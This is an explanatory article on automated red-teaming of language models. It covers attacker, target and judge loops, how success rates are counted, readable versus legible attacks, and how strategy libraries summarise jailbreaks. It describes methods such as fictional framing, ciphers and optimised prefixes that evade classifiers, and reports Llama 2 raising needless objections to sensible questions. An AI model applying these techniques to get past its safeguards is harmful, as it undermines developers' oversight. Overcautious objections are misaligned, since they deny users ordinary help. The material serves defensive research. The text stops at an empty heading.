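# Making automatically generated jailbreak strategies understandable to human overseers

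## What automated red-teaming produces and who has to read it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, can help with tasks their developers don't want them to help with. Developers therefore add safeguards. They train a model to refuse some requests, and they use input and output filters and monitoring to catch harmful output that the training doesn't prevent. A jailbreak is an input, or a whole conversation, that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find such failures before someone else does. In automated red-teaming, software, usually another language model, searches for jailbreaks and finds them faster than people can read them. The people responsible for a model therefore mostly read descriptions instead, often written by a model, which explain in plain language what a way of attacking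 does and why it seems to work.

A deployed model usually has several safeguards against harmful answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the safety report released with a family of models, describes training the models to refuse and adding monitors around them. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology or hacking and passes anything relevant to a slower reasoning model, which blocks answers in the high-risk categories. On the two larger models, further classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through. OpenAI can also suspend accounts that repeatedly set off the monitors. A jailbreak that works on the model alone may therefore fail against the product with these safeguards in place.

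A prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, although the two often appear together. Suppose a developer rules that its model must never write limericks. A user who finds a phrasing that gets one has jailbroken the model. If a user instead asks for a summary of a web page where a stranger has planted an instruction to add a limerick, and the model adds one the user didn't want, that is a prompt injection. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an OpenAI attack model aimed mainly at prompt injection, defines it as getting a model to follow untrusted instructions that conflict with what the developer or user intended. The paper also counts direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. These are harder to distinguish from jailbreaks because the user writes the attack in both cases, but a jailbreak targets limits on content,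 while an injection targets the ranking of whose instructions count. A model can be good at one and poor at the other, so a result for injections may not hold for jailbreaks.

### The loop

According to the survey *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), most automated attack systems built on language models share one design. An attacker model writes an attack, meaning one concrete prompt or conversation. The target, the model under test, answers it. A judge reads and scores the answer, and the attacker uses the score to revise the attack and try again.

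Under the limerick rule, for example, the attacker first asks for a limerick, the target refuses, and the judge gives 1 out of 5. On the second attempt, the attacker sets the request in a story about a village poetry contest. The target describes the contest and quotes two rhyming lines, so the judge gives 3, noting that the poem is incomplete. The attacker then keeps the contest, asks for the remaining lines and gets them. The judge gives 5, and the system records a success. The log doesn't show whether the target complied because of the story, the contest, or just because the attacker asked for the poem in pieces.

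The judge can be a list of keywords, a trained classifier, a language model or a person. Keyword lists take little compute but miss whatever their writers did not anticipate. Language models can return a yes or no, a rating on a scale or a continuous score, and developers often ask them for a rationale. People are the most reliable judges of subtle cases, as Purpura and colleagues note, but they are slow and disagree about what counts as a success.

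Someone also has to decide which attacks the judge should reject. When Wallace and colleagues trained their attacker on jailbreaks, they discarded attacks that already contained the forbidden content and asked only for a superficial change, such as a translation. Even with such rules, people need to check the verdicts. When Wallace and colleagues reran a set of human-written injections against GPT-5.6, human inspection showed that the one recorded success was a grading error.

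### Attack success rate

The usual summary of a run is the attack success rate (ASR), which has two common definitions that give different numbers. Purpura and colleagues divide successes by total attempts. Wallace and colleagues measure the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds, where a test case is one goal in one setting.

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{attempts}} = \frac{\text{successful attempts}}{\text{all attempts}} \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{cases}} = \frac{\text{test cases with at least one success}}{\text{all test cases}}$$

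Say the developer bans four kinds of verse and the attacker gets five attempts at each.

| Test case | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Limerick | 5 | 3 |
| Sonnet | 5 | 1 |
| Haiku | 5 | 0 |
| Riddle | 5 | 0 |

Counting attempts, the rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%. Counting test cases, it is 2 out of 4, or 50%.

An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 2%, this is 26% after 15 attempts and 87% after 100. Real attackers revise as they go, so their attempts are not independent and the formula is only a rough guide. Still, it shows why a patient attacker can easily break a target that resists 98% of individual attacks.

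OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the September report on a later and stronger model, uses both ways of counting. On OpenAI's internal test of indirect injections, which averages over single queries, Astra resisted 99.79%. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that builds red-teaming tools, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. The two tests use different attacks, so counting explains only part of the difference, but a reader who doesn't notice that one figure is per query and the other covers 15 attempts will think one of them is a mistake. For jailbreaks that unfold over a conversation, OpenAI uses the stricter count, in which the model passes only if it resists all $n$ attempts.

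The rate also depends on which safeguards were running, so a figure reported without that set-up is close to useless. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found for GPT-5.6 (one that works across many prohibited requests without redesign) and applied it to a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% for the model with no jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced its ability. In the first internal campaign against the safeguards, the model completed 10.0% of the tasks under the same attack, and after repairs it completed none.

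### From hand-written tests to machine search

Before 2022, people wrote most of these tests by hand, or wrote the templates and code that produced them. This was expensive and left gaps. Microsoft had prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse, but had to withdraw it in 2016 after users provoked it into posting racist messages.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) prompted a language model to list questions one might ask someone. They put half a million of these to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters and used a classifier to flag the offensive replies. The questions were mostly ordinary and hardly jailbreaks in the present sense, but the setup already had an attacker, a target and a judge. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of the questions, a total of 18,444 failures. A person spending half a minute on each would need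 about 154 hours to read them all.

They then used the judge's scores to improve the attacker. One method put successful questions into the attacker's prompt as examples, another fine-tuned the attacker on its successes, and a third used reinforcement learning, with the judge's score as the reward. In the most aggressive reinforcement learning run, the rate rose above 40%, more than ten times what it had been before. But 78% of the questions in that run contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had settled on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Most of what it found was the same attack repeated.

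To make sense of the results, Perez and colleagues represented each question that drew a harmful reply as the average of its word vectors and grouped the questions into 100 clusters. This was an early attempt at the summarising that developers now depend on. They also warned about errors in the classifier that judges replies. False alarms can still give people candidates to check, but missed harmful replies hide whole kinds of failure from reviewers and from any later summary.

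The scale has grown a great deal since. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The search combined optimisation, reinforcement learning and extra computation at test time, and OpenAI planned to continue automated red-teaming for as long as the models are in use. For GPT-6 Astra two months later, OpenAI replayed the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds with its latest attackers.

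People still do part of this work. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe how OpenAI recruits outside red-teamers and uses their findings in risk assessments and automated tests. Four private organisations attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month before launch, using both expert testing and automated methods. People and machines may also find different things. In the 2022 comparison, 36% of the questions written by paid human adversaries were offensive, against 2.3% of those from the simplest automated method.

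### What lands on the reader's desk

An attacker with access to a target model's weights can search for the string of characters that most raises the chance of a forbidden answer. The result usually looks like noise, and Purpura and colleagues call such attacks "entirely uninterpretable". Developers can often block them by rejecting text to which a language model assigns very low probability, but a person who reads the string learns almost nothing about why it worked. Attacks that use ciphers or odd encodings are somewhat easier to interpret, but someone who decodes the message may still not know why the disguise got past the safeguard.

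Fluent prompts and conversations are readable. Perez and colleagues wanted well-formed language because real users write that way. The output is still hard to review, partly because there is so much of it and partly because conversations can be long. A conversation can start with harmless questions and escalate so gradually that no single message looks like the attack, so a reader may understand every sentence without being able to tell which ones mattered.

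Other systems report strategies, which are reusable methods of attack that many different prompts can carry out. A strategy usually comes with a name and a definition. For the limerick rule, an entry might read "Village contest: present the forbidden verse as an entry that a character has to recite." Some attackers keep libraries of these entries and draw on them in later runs. An entry takes ten seconds to read, which is an advantage over a transcript, but unlike a transcript it is a claim about what the prompts have in common, and that claim can be wrong.

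The newest material looks more like the output of a small research project. The attack agent that Wallace and colleagues built can write and run code that fills in templates, repeats strings or combines strategies. In one set-up, it also carries lessons from one attempt to the next and picks which task to attack. The reader then receives a program, a record of trials and the agent's notes on its conclusions. The notes are the easiest part to read, but the program is what actually ran.

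### The readers and their decisions

Safety engineers see this material first. They have to work out whether a finding is real, whether it duplicates an earlier one, and which safeguard to change. The fixes vary widely. For example, OpenAI reviewed more than a dozen vulnerability reports from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Some led to product changes, some to changes in how the company enforced its policies, and some to further training of classifiers. After a red-teaming campaign, OpenAI also checks whether the examples break an existing policy or call for a new one, then turns usable examples into repeatable tests for later models.

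The people who train classifiers make a narrower decision about which examples to add and how to label them. They need to know what a strategy's variants have in common, because a model trained on a limited set of attacks can fit their particular patterns and remain vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. They also need examples of harmless prompts that resemble the attacks, because a filter that blocks every mention of village contests would stop the limericks but also block many people organising real contests.

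The people who decide whether to release a model will probably never read a transcript. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. They must judge whether the remaining jailbreaks are serious enough to hold a model back or restrict who can use it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of that model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. It also says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the company was working with others in the industry on a common rating system for jailbreaks. The refusal rate is useful, but it doesn't show how much harm someone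 could do with responses to the other 8.5% of requests.

Outside evaluators must decide where to attack next and whether a developer's repair holds. They include the UK institute, private red-teaming companies and now Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI named the last four in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, its November 2026 announcement of independent evaluations of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Government officials usually see none of the attacks, but they must judge from company documents whether a company is managing its risks as the law requires. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

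The UK institute's testing of GPT-5.6 illustrates the problem these readers face. In every round up to launch, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific ones it received, but the institute still expected further red-teaming to surface similar ones. A better filter on wording may be enough if the jailbreaks share wording, but it will miss the next one if they share a way of presenting the purpose of the request. A release decision that relied on the filter would then have relied on the wrong safeguard. The engineer needs to know how the jailbreaks are similar in enough detail to build a repair, and the official needs the same answer in a paragraph. What does a description have to contain to serve them both?

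## Readable attacks and legible strategies

The engineer and the official both need to understand how an attack works, and they may be able to read it without understanding it. An attack is readable if a person can read its text as ordinary language. A strategy is legible if a person understands it well enough to recognise new attacks that use it and to predict when they will work. Software can estimate readability from the text alone, but checking legibility requires a reader and attacks that the reader hasn't seen.

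The usual estimate of readability is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model $\pi$ that predicts it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)^{-1/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$. The measure is low for ordinary prose and very high for random characters, but it is rough in between. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists three grammatical attack prompts that a person could easily read, yet their log-likelihoods under one model are −26, −83 and −88. Part of the gap comes from length, because these figures are sums over tokens.

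Readability and legibility can occur together or separately:

| | Legible strategy | Strategy that is not legible |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable text** | Role-play, such as asking for a limerick as an entry in a village contest | A fluent, innocent-looking question that triggers a failure for no visible reason |
| **Unreadable text** | A request written in code | A nonsense suffix that an optimiser found |

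Someone who knows the village-contest strategy can recognize it when the attack uses a wedding toast or a school play instead. They can also predict that the strategy will fail if the developer trains the target to treat verse inside a story the same way as any other verse. That prediction may be wrong, because a clear description can still be wrong about why the strategy works.

An encoded request looks like gibberish, but what the attacker did can be described in one sentence. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study from May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues measured how much ability five Claude models lose under 28 jailbreaks. Nineteen of the 28 used ciphers. The team chose the set for breadth, from bug bounty reports, expert red-teamers and published papers, so that proportion doesn't show how common ciphers are in real attacks. But most of the 28 came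 from experienced people attacking deployed safeguards, so ciphers matter outside academic papers too.

The study's catalogue describes each jailbreak in a line or two, which is enough to recognise another instance of most of the ciphers. An engineer can't tell from the description what to repair, but can predict that the attack will be useful only if the target can decode the message. When Zhu and colleagues audited transcripts from a benchmark of difficult science questions, decoding success correlated strongly with performance on the task (r = 0.793), and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the weaker Haiku 4.5 could not.

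The catalogue also has two entries for strings that an optimiser found. Both record how the string was made, but not which part of it works or why, so they are of little use to a reader who can't look inside the model. Some optimised strings are easier to understand than they look, though. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) reports recognisable strategies, including role-play, in strings whose search began from random noise. Many real attacks also combine categories, for instance by putting a cipher inside a role-play, so a reader may understand one part of an attack but not another.

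### A question about a cat

Good examples of fluent, harmless-looking questions that break a model are harder to find, and one of the most striking is doubtful. It comes from *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, in which Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) wanted to stop attackers from repeating themselves, as the attacker of Perez and colleagues had done with its questions about being invisible. They rewarded their attacker for high toxicity scores and for prompts unlike its earlier ones. The attacker was GPT-2, with only 137 million parameters. It found 196 prompts that drew replies the judge rated as toxic from a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained to avoid such replies. One prompt asked how to find out whether the user's cat was a good friend, and the judge gave the reply a toxicity probability of 0.9871.

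Llama 2 had written a polite statement that cats can't be friends with humans because cats are not sentient. This is wrong and rather odd, but few people would call it toxic, so it is unclear whether the attacker exploited the target or the judge.

The target does seem to have had a fault. Its standing instructions were to explain the problem whenever a question "does not make any sense", and most of the replies that Hong and colleagues print contain such an objection, often to sensible questions. In one, Llama 2 wrote that dogs and cats cannot live in the same house. The fault was excessive caution, but the system recorded it as toxicity. The judge was a classifier trained on a dataset of implicit hate speech, where statements that some group lacks ordinary human abilities are presumably common, and a sentence about the limited cognitive abilities of cats has a similar form. This explanation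 is a guess, but it fits most of the printed examples.

Hong and colleagues checked whether their attacker had overfitted to its judge by comparing the classifier from their main experiments with two others, and found correlations of 0.95 and 0.92. With GPT-4's verdicts as the reference, the classifier's precision was 0.71, so about 29% of the replies it flagged were false positives. However, they ran this check on replies from Dolly, which had much weaker safety training and produced plenty of offensive text. A judge that is fairly accurate on those replies can still misjudge Llama 2's polite objections.

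Lee and colleagues found a closely related failure when they trained an attacker against Llama 2 with a hate-speech classifier as the judge. The classifier gave scores between 0.72 and 0.96 to the four plain refusals printed in their paper. Llama Guard, a classifier built to check conversations with chatbots, gave the same refusals scores near zero. They report that the curiosity method had this problem too, and when they reran it with Llama Guard as the judge, it found no successful prompts against Llama 2. A different classifier scored the cat question, so these results don't prove that its score was a judge error, but they make that the most likely explanation.

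It also changes how to read a small human study in the 2024 paper. Sixteen people each spent five minutes trying to get toxic replies from Llama 2, and none of their 100 attempts scored above 0.5. Hong and colleagues took this as evidence that automated red-teaming is strong. Another possible explanation is that people trying to provoke toxic replies don't think to ask about their cats, so they never trigger the judge's mistakes.

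Once a reader suspects that the judge is at fault, the strategy behind the cat question becomes fairly easy to understand. It is to ask something that leads the target to deny that an animal or person can do a thing, because the classifier will flag the denial. An unexplained success is therefore a reason to read the reply before theorising about the target.

Lee and colleagues trained another attacker, this time with Llama Guard as the judge, whose prompts are a better candidate for "readable but not legible". It converged on almost identical prompts, which drew unsafe replies from Google's Gemma 2B 98% of the time and from Mistral 7B 91% of the time. The same prompts never worked on nine other models, including a later version of Gemma 2B. Training penalised text that strayed far from natural language, so the prompts were probably readable, but it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted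 from reading them which models they would work on.

Judge errors are common enough to matter. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared a dedicated safety classifier with three general chat models prompted to grade answers. The classifier caught 97.4% of the real successes, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was a false alarm. The chat models raised few false alarms but caught between 6% and 65% of the real successes. An attacker learns from its judge's errors, and so does anyone who later writes a description based on the recorded successes.

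### Does training for success make attacks less readable?

An attacker rewarded only for success has no reason to write ordinary language. Most training methods therefore add a penalty. In its common form, the attacker $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $R(y)$ is the judge's score for the target's reply $y$, and the second term measures how far the attacker has moved from an ordinary language model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the attacker closer to normal text. *Active Attacks* (2025), which uses such a term, gives its purpose as keeping prompts "natural and comprehensible rather than collapsing into adversarial artifacts".

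When Hong and colleagues raised the penalty's weight, $\beta$, their attacker's prompts became more varied but less successful, and no setting gave both variety and success. In their tests on chat models, they also added a separate penalty for gibberish. It was easy to satisfy, yet some of the prompts counted as successful are barely readable, including one that repeats "in any way" over and over. Lee and colleagues warn that giving too much weight to the toxicity score will probably lead the attacker to strange text that exploits quirks of the classifier. The choice of judge also matters. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), early attackers trained on a single goal with a simple detector tended to produce less complex attacks and exploit the reward more often. The researchers found no significant examples of this when they used detailed instructions and varied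 language-model judges.

The most detailed measurements come from Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, a study from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University. Many benchmarks give the attacker a fixed list of forbidden requests. Here it gets 14 policies, each describing a whole class of harmful content, and writes thousands of prompts for each one. Hu and colleagues then score the attacker on three measures besides its success rate:

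$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\mathbf{1}(x_p > N) \qquad \text{Diversity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} n_p \qquad \text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{real}}}{\text{PPL}_p}$$

$P$ is the number of policies and $x_p$ is the number of distinct successful prompts for policy $p$. The threshold $N$ is 1,000 out of 10,000 attempts, so a policy counts as covered if more than 10% of attempts succeed. The researchers use clustering to estimate $n_p$, the number of topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts. Fidelity, their measure of human-readability, compares the perplexity of real users' prompts with that of the attacks, using a model tuned on real prompts. If real prompts had a perplexity of 30 and the attacks 60, fidelity would be 0.5.

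The main experiment used Gemma 3 27B as the attacker, Llama 3.1 8B as the target and Llama Guard 3 as the judge. A prompt counted as successful only if the judge rated all five sampled replies unsafe, which is stricter than either usual definition of attack success rate.

| Attacker | Coverage (%) | Success rate (%) | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 64.3 | 21.1 | 196.1 | 0.475 |
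| No extra training, steered towards real prompts | 57.1 | 12.6 | 175.9 | 0.498 |
| Trained for success | 92.9 | 56.2 | 181.9 | 0.433 |
| Trained for success and fidelity | 85.9 | 50.9 | 169.2 | 0.553 |
| Trained for success and diversity | 85.9 | 52.5 | 346.4 | 0.436 |
| Trained for all three | 85.9 | 48.4 | 321.0 | 0.506 |

Training for success alone nearly tripled the success rate and raised coverage from nine policies to 13. The attacker had seen no successful training examples for at least four of those 13. Fidelity fell from 0.475 to 0.433, and diversity also fell slightly. So optimising for success pushed the attacks away from how real users write, but not far. Their perplexity was roughly 2.1 times that of real prompts before training and about 2.3 times afterwards.

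The researchers recovered the lost fidelity by adding pairs of successful prompts to the training data and teaching the attacker to prefer the more natural one in each pair. This raised fidelity to 0.553 and lowered the success rate by about five percentage points. Steering an untrained attacker, by mixing its next-token probabilities with those of a model tuned on real prompts, lowered the success rate by 8.5 points and raised fidelity much less. The attacker trained for all three goals beat the untrained one on every measure, although it succeeded somewhat less often than the attacker trained for success alone.

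These results probably understate how far optimisation can push an attack from ordinary language. The attacker was a chat model that wrote fluent text from the start, and training only changed which of its prompts it produced most often. An algorithm that swaps individual tokens doesn't start from fluent text. Some of the recorded successes were also false, since human reviewers checked 140 prompts that the judge had counted as successes and found at least one harmful reply for only 118. Fidelity measures likeness to real prompts, so a readable request in an unusual style would score badly.

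### Whether to require readable attacks

Readable attacks can succeed more often than unreadable ones. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, Hu and colleagues succeeded at least once on 99.5% of requests against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using up to 30 readable prompts per request. The best unreadable methods in their comparison reached 88.7% and 91.2%. The attack did worse on some later models than on these two from 2024, reaching 70.5% against Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14.0% against GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting.

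Some of the reported success of unreadable attacks may also come from judging errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges often did little better than chance. Best-of-N, one of the attacks it examined, makes random changes to a prompt's characters and samples many replies, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. The researchers corrected each success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, so a reported rate of 80% would become 20% if the precision were 0.25. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest rate before the correction and the lowest after it. People labelled only replies that another automated judge had flagged, so these figures describe performance on difficult cases, not all replies.

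The main argument for requiring readable attacks is that they are realistic. An earlier version of *Jailbreak-Zero* argues that a deployed model should prioritize refusing harmful requests from actual users over refusing synthetic nonsense. A developer who wants to know how often a product will break its rules in normal use needs test prompts that resemble normal use. Readable attacks also get past filters that reject improbable text, and they are easier to review. A person can check a prompt without decoding it, spot duplicate findings and judge whether a reply answers the request.

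The objection to requiring readable prompts is that attackers can use unreadable ones. The same version of *Jailbreak-Zero* acknowledges that unreadable prompts can raise coverage and success, so excluding them from a search may make a model look safer than it is. In the Anthropic catalogue, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks are ciphers and two more are optimised strings, so a search limited to ordinary language would probably have missed three quarters of them.

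One of those two strings was the strongest attack in the study. Boundary Point Jailbreaking automatically searches for a prefix that gets a request past a classifier, without access to the classifier's internals. Zhu and colleagues ran it against Anthropic's deployed classifiers and got 135 prefixes from a single run. On 25 harmful biology prompts, the attack evaded the classifier 92–100% of the time across three protected models, while the models lost less than 5% of their performance on benchmark questions. The next strongest attack, which hides the request behind a pretext, reached 84% on two of the three models and reduced performance by 10–14%. A search for readable attacks might well have found the pretext and given the developer something useful to fix, but it would have missed the more serious weakness. The test covered one classifier, so it doesn't show that the prefixes would get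 past account monitoring or other safeguards.

Realism is a good reason to require readable prompts when estimating how often ordinary users will cause a failure, but a poor one when testing whether a determined attacker can cause one. Hu and colleagues similarly recommend that developers prioritise coverage when looking for risks and fidelity when estimating violation rates in live traffic. Reviewers need a legible strategy, and a readable prompt is only a rough substitute. Developers can allow ciphers in a search without making review much harder, as long as each finding includes a sentence explaining the code. Optimised strings are more difficult because there may be no such explanation, but the developer can still record how the search found them and rerun it after each repair.

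## Summaries written after an attack succeeds

The names and definitions in a strategy library usually come from another model, a summariser, which reads the logged prompts and sometimes the replies after an attack has worked. (Some systems instead start from a description and search for attacks that fit it.) The summariser has no access to what happened inside the target model, so its definition is a guess about why the attack worked. The four systems below all store that guess without testing it separately.

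### How AutoDAN-Turbo names a strategy

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. It defines a strategy as any text that raises the judge's score when the attacker adds it. To find such text, the system first attacks 50 requests repeatedly with an empty library and records every prompt, reply and score. It then draws two records for the same request at random. If one scored higher, the summariser receives both prompts and replies, with instructions to explain why the second attack was stronger.

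The summariser returns a name and a one-sentence definition, and the system adds the stronger prompt as an example. The summariser's input also includes the names and definitions already in the library, but not the examples, which the researchers left out to save tokens. If the summariser matches the new case to an existing entry, it returns that entry instead of writing a new one. After this warm-up, the system continues to learn by comparing each attempt with the one before it.

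The library files each entry under an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, in this case the target's reply to the weaker attempt. When the target later gives a similar reply, the attacker retrieves the strategies that once improved on it, preferring those that raised the score most. This suits an attacker who has just received a refusal and needs something else to try, but an engineer who wants to find every strategy that relies on role-play would have to read through the definitions.

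### From two transcripts to one entry

The earlier limerick log illustrates what this process leaves out. The direct request scored 1, the village contest 3, and the contest with a request for the remaining lines 5. Suppose the target was really reacting to the word "limerick", which the last message happened not to contain.

| Step | Result | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The judge scores the replies | 1, 3 and 5 | The judge's note that the second poem was incomplete |
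| The system draws two attempts | The first and the third | The second attempt, in which the contest produced only two lines |
| The summariser names the difference | "Storytelling" | The request for the remaining lines, and the missing word |
| The summariser writes a definition | "Places a request inside a story so that answering seems part of the plot" | The contest, the kind of verse, and the fact that this worked once on one target |
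| The summariser checks the library | No match, although the library has an entry called "Fictional framing" | The connection between the two entries |
| The system stores the entry | A name, a definition and an example prompt | The wording of both replies |

AutoDAN-Turbo also stores the weaker prompt and the difference in score, so a reader could, with effort, reconstruct part of the comparison. It keeps no replies except the first, which it stores only as an embedding.

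The definition is easy to read but wrong. An engineer who trusted it would train the target to be careful with stories, and a plain request for five funny lines rhyming AABBA would still work. The attacker could also succeed with the same entry by imitating its example prompt, which doesn't contain the forbidden word either. A library can therefore be very effective even when its definitions are false.

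### What later systems changed

*ASTRA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises failed attacks as well as successful ones. A judge scores each attack from 1 to 10. Strategies from attacks that score 10 go into an "effective" library, those from other attacks that score above 5 into a "promising" one, and the rest into an "ineffective" one. Each entry has a name, a description, an example and a guide to using, improving or avoiding the strategy. The summariser also has a stricter matching rule, which treats two strategies as the same only if their technique and intent are identical. This should prevent some careless merging. But the summariser has less evidence than AutoDAN-Turbo's. In the printed instructions and pseudocode, the only part of the attack it receives is the prompt, so it has to explain a success without the target's reply or a weaker attempt for comparison.

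In *SRTJ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the summariser reads a successful prompt along with any failed ones and writes a one-sentence definition that must not mention the topic. For the limerick attack, the definition could mention a story but not verse. A further step converts the definition into labels for strategy, format, tone and constraints, and discards any that aren't in a fixed vocabulary. Leaving out the topic makes the definition easier to apply to new cases, and the labels let a reader quickly see what two rules have in common. However, some attacks work because of their topic, for instance when a classifier covers one subject badly, and a topic-free definition can't include that explanation.

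The instructions also restrict the summariser to persuasion techniques, linguistic structure, cognitive biases and role-play. It therefore cannot answer that the judge made a mistake, though the cat question suggests that this is sometimes the right answer.

*JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops strategies from attacks that failed. The system first tries a library of 16 strategies from earlier work. It then sorts the requests that the target still resisted into groups by type of harm, and a model reads the prompts, replies and verdicts in each group to find recurring reasons for failure. A model then revises an old strategy, combines several or writes a new one. The result is a "skill", a file that explains what the strategy does, when to use it and how to carry it out.

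This is an improvement because the diagnosis draws on many cases and the model writes the new description before the strategy has succeeded, which makes the description a little more like a prediction. However, requests about the same type of harm can fail for unrelated reasons, so a group may have no shared cause.

### Explanations from very few cases

Two paragraph-long prompts can differ in dozens of ways, and a single comparison can't show which difference mattered. AutoDAN-Turbo's scorer uses half-point steps, so a small change in score is enough to produce a new strategy. The paper's text requires the second score to be higher, but the pseudocode for the later learning stage also accepts a tie. The summariser would then have to explain an improvement that didn't happen, and its instructions don't give it the option of answering that the cause is unclear.

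Some of the 2024 entries don't fit their examples. One, called "Prospective Imaginative Engagement", is supposed to have the target imagine a future in which it has already done what the attacker wants. In the stored example, the attacker instead pretends that the target answered the question last week and asks for a summary. Another entry refers to hypnosis, but in its example the attacker surrounds the request with an irrelevant description of grazing sheep and openly tells the target to ignore the description. Other entries fit their examples well, such as "Double Bind", in which the attacker offers the target a choice between two options that both amount to compliance.

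The sample entries from ASTRA have a different problem. One strategy listed as effective disguises requests as fiction for games or stories. Another, listed as ineffective, uses academic framing, but its example also asks for video game concepts. Someone who read both entries couldn't predict whether the next request about a fictional game would work. The guide for the ineffective entry recommends asking for scholarly critiques of harmful views, which is a different and harmless request, and doesn't explain why the strategy failed. Perhaps the summariser's own safety training influenced what it wrote.

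### Familiar names

AutoDAN-Turbo's summariser receives a list of 41 ready-made strategy names "to reduce your workload". Forty are persuasion techniques, such as anchoring, reciprocity and time pressure, and the last is for a plain query with no persuasion. Liu, Li and colleagues say their system finds strategies without human help or a predefined scope. That may be true of the attacks, since the attacker begins without the list, but the summariser's descriptions start from a vocabulary that people supplied. The example strategy on the paper's first page combines expert testimony with the experience of users, both of which are very close to names on the list.

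Standard names make entries easier to compare than if the summariser invented a new term each time. But these names also imply a theory of why the attack worked. "Reciprocity" suggests that the target complied because it felt it owed the user something, when a filter may just have missed a word. A reader who knows the term from psychology will probably find the explanation more convincing than the evidence justifies.

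SRTJ's fixed vocabulary keeps labels that the model made up out of the library, but a new kind of attack has to go under existing labels until someone adds a new one.

### Merging and splitting entries

The number of strategies in a library depends partly on how readily the summariser treats something as new, so it doesn't measure how many weaknesses the target has. Liu, Li and colleagues took a library of 21 strategies built against Llama 2 7B and let seven models continue attacking the same target. The libraries ended up with 21 to 35 entries. Better attackers probably found more strategies, but the models may also have differed in what they counted as new.

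Liu, Chen and colleagues measured duplication in ASTRA's 418 entries by comparing embeddings and removing entries whose similarity to another exceeded a threshold.

| Similarity threshold | Effective (134 entries) | Promising (116) | Ineffective (168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 26.1% removed | 18.1% | 32.1% |
| 0.90 | 8.2% | 4.3% | 13.7% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |

They conclude that most entries are distinct. But the number of duplicates in the effective library ranges from none at the strictest threshold to about 35 at the loosest, and nobody checked which threshold best matches human judgement of whether two strategies are the same. Similar wording is also an imperfect sign of a similar mechanism. "Storytelling" and "Fictional framing" could be one strategy under two names, while two entries about role-play could exploit different weaknesses.

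SRTJ saves readers more work. After five rounds against Llama 3 8B, it had 56 rules totalling 44,789 tokens, about a sixth of the text in a version that stored every successful prompt (171 entries and 277,601 tokens). The rules still average 800 tokens despite their one-sentence definitions, presumably because the system stores example prompts with them. Most rules were also provisional, with 42 still in short-term memory and only eight promoted to long-term memory for repeated success. A reader with limited time could sensibly start with those eight, but their success doesn't show that their definitions are right or that the system merged the right cases. Developers who want stable categories need separate rules for assigning attacks to them.

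### What the tests measured

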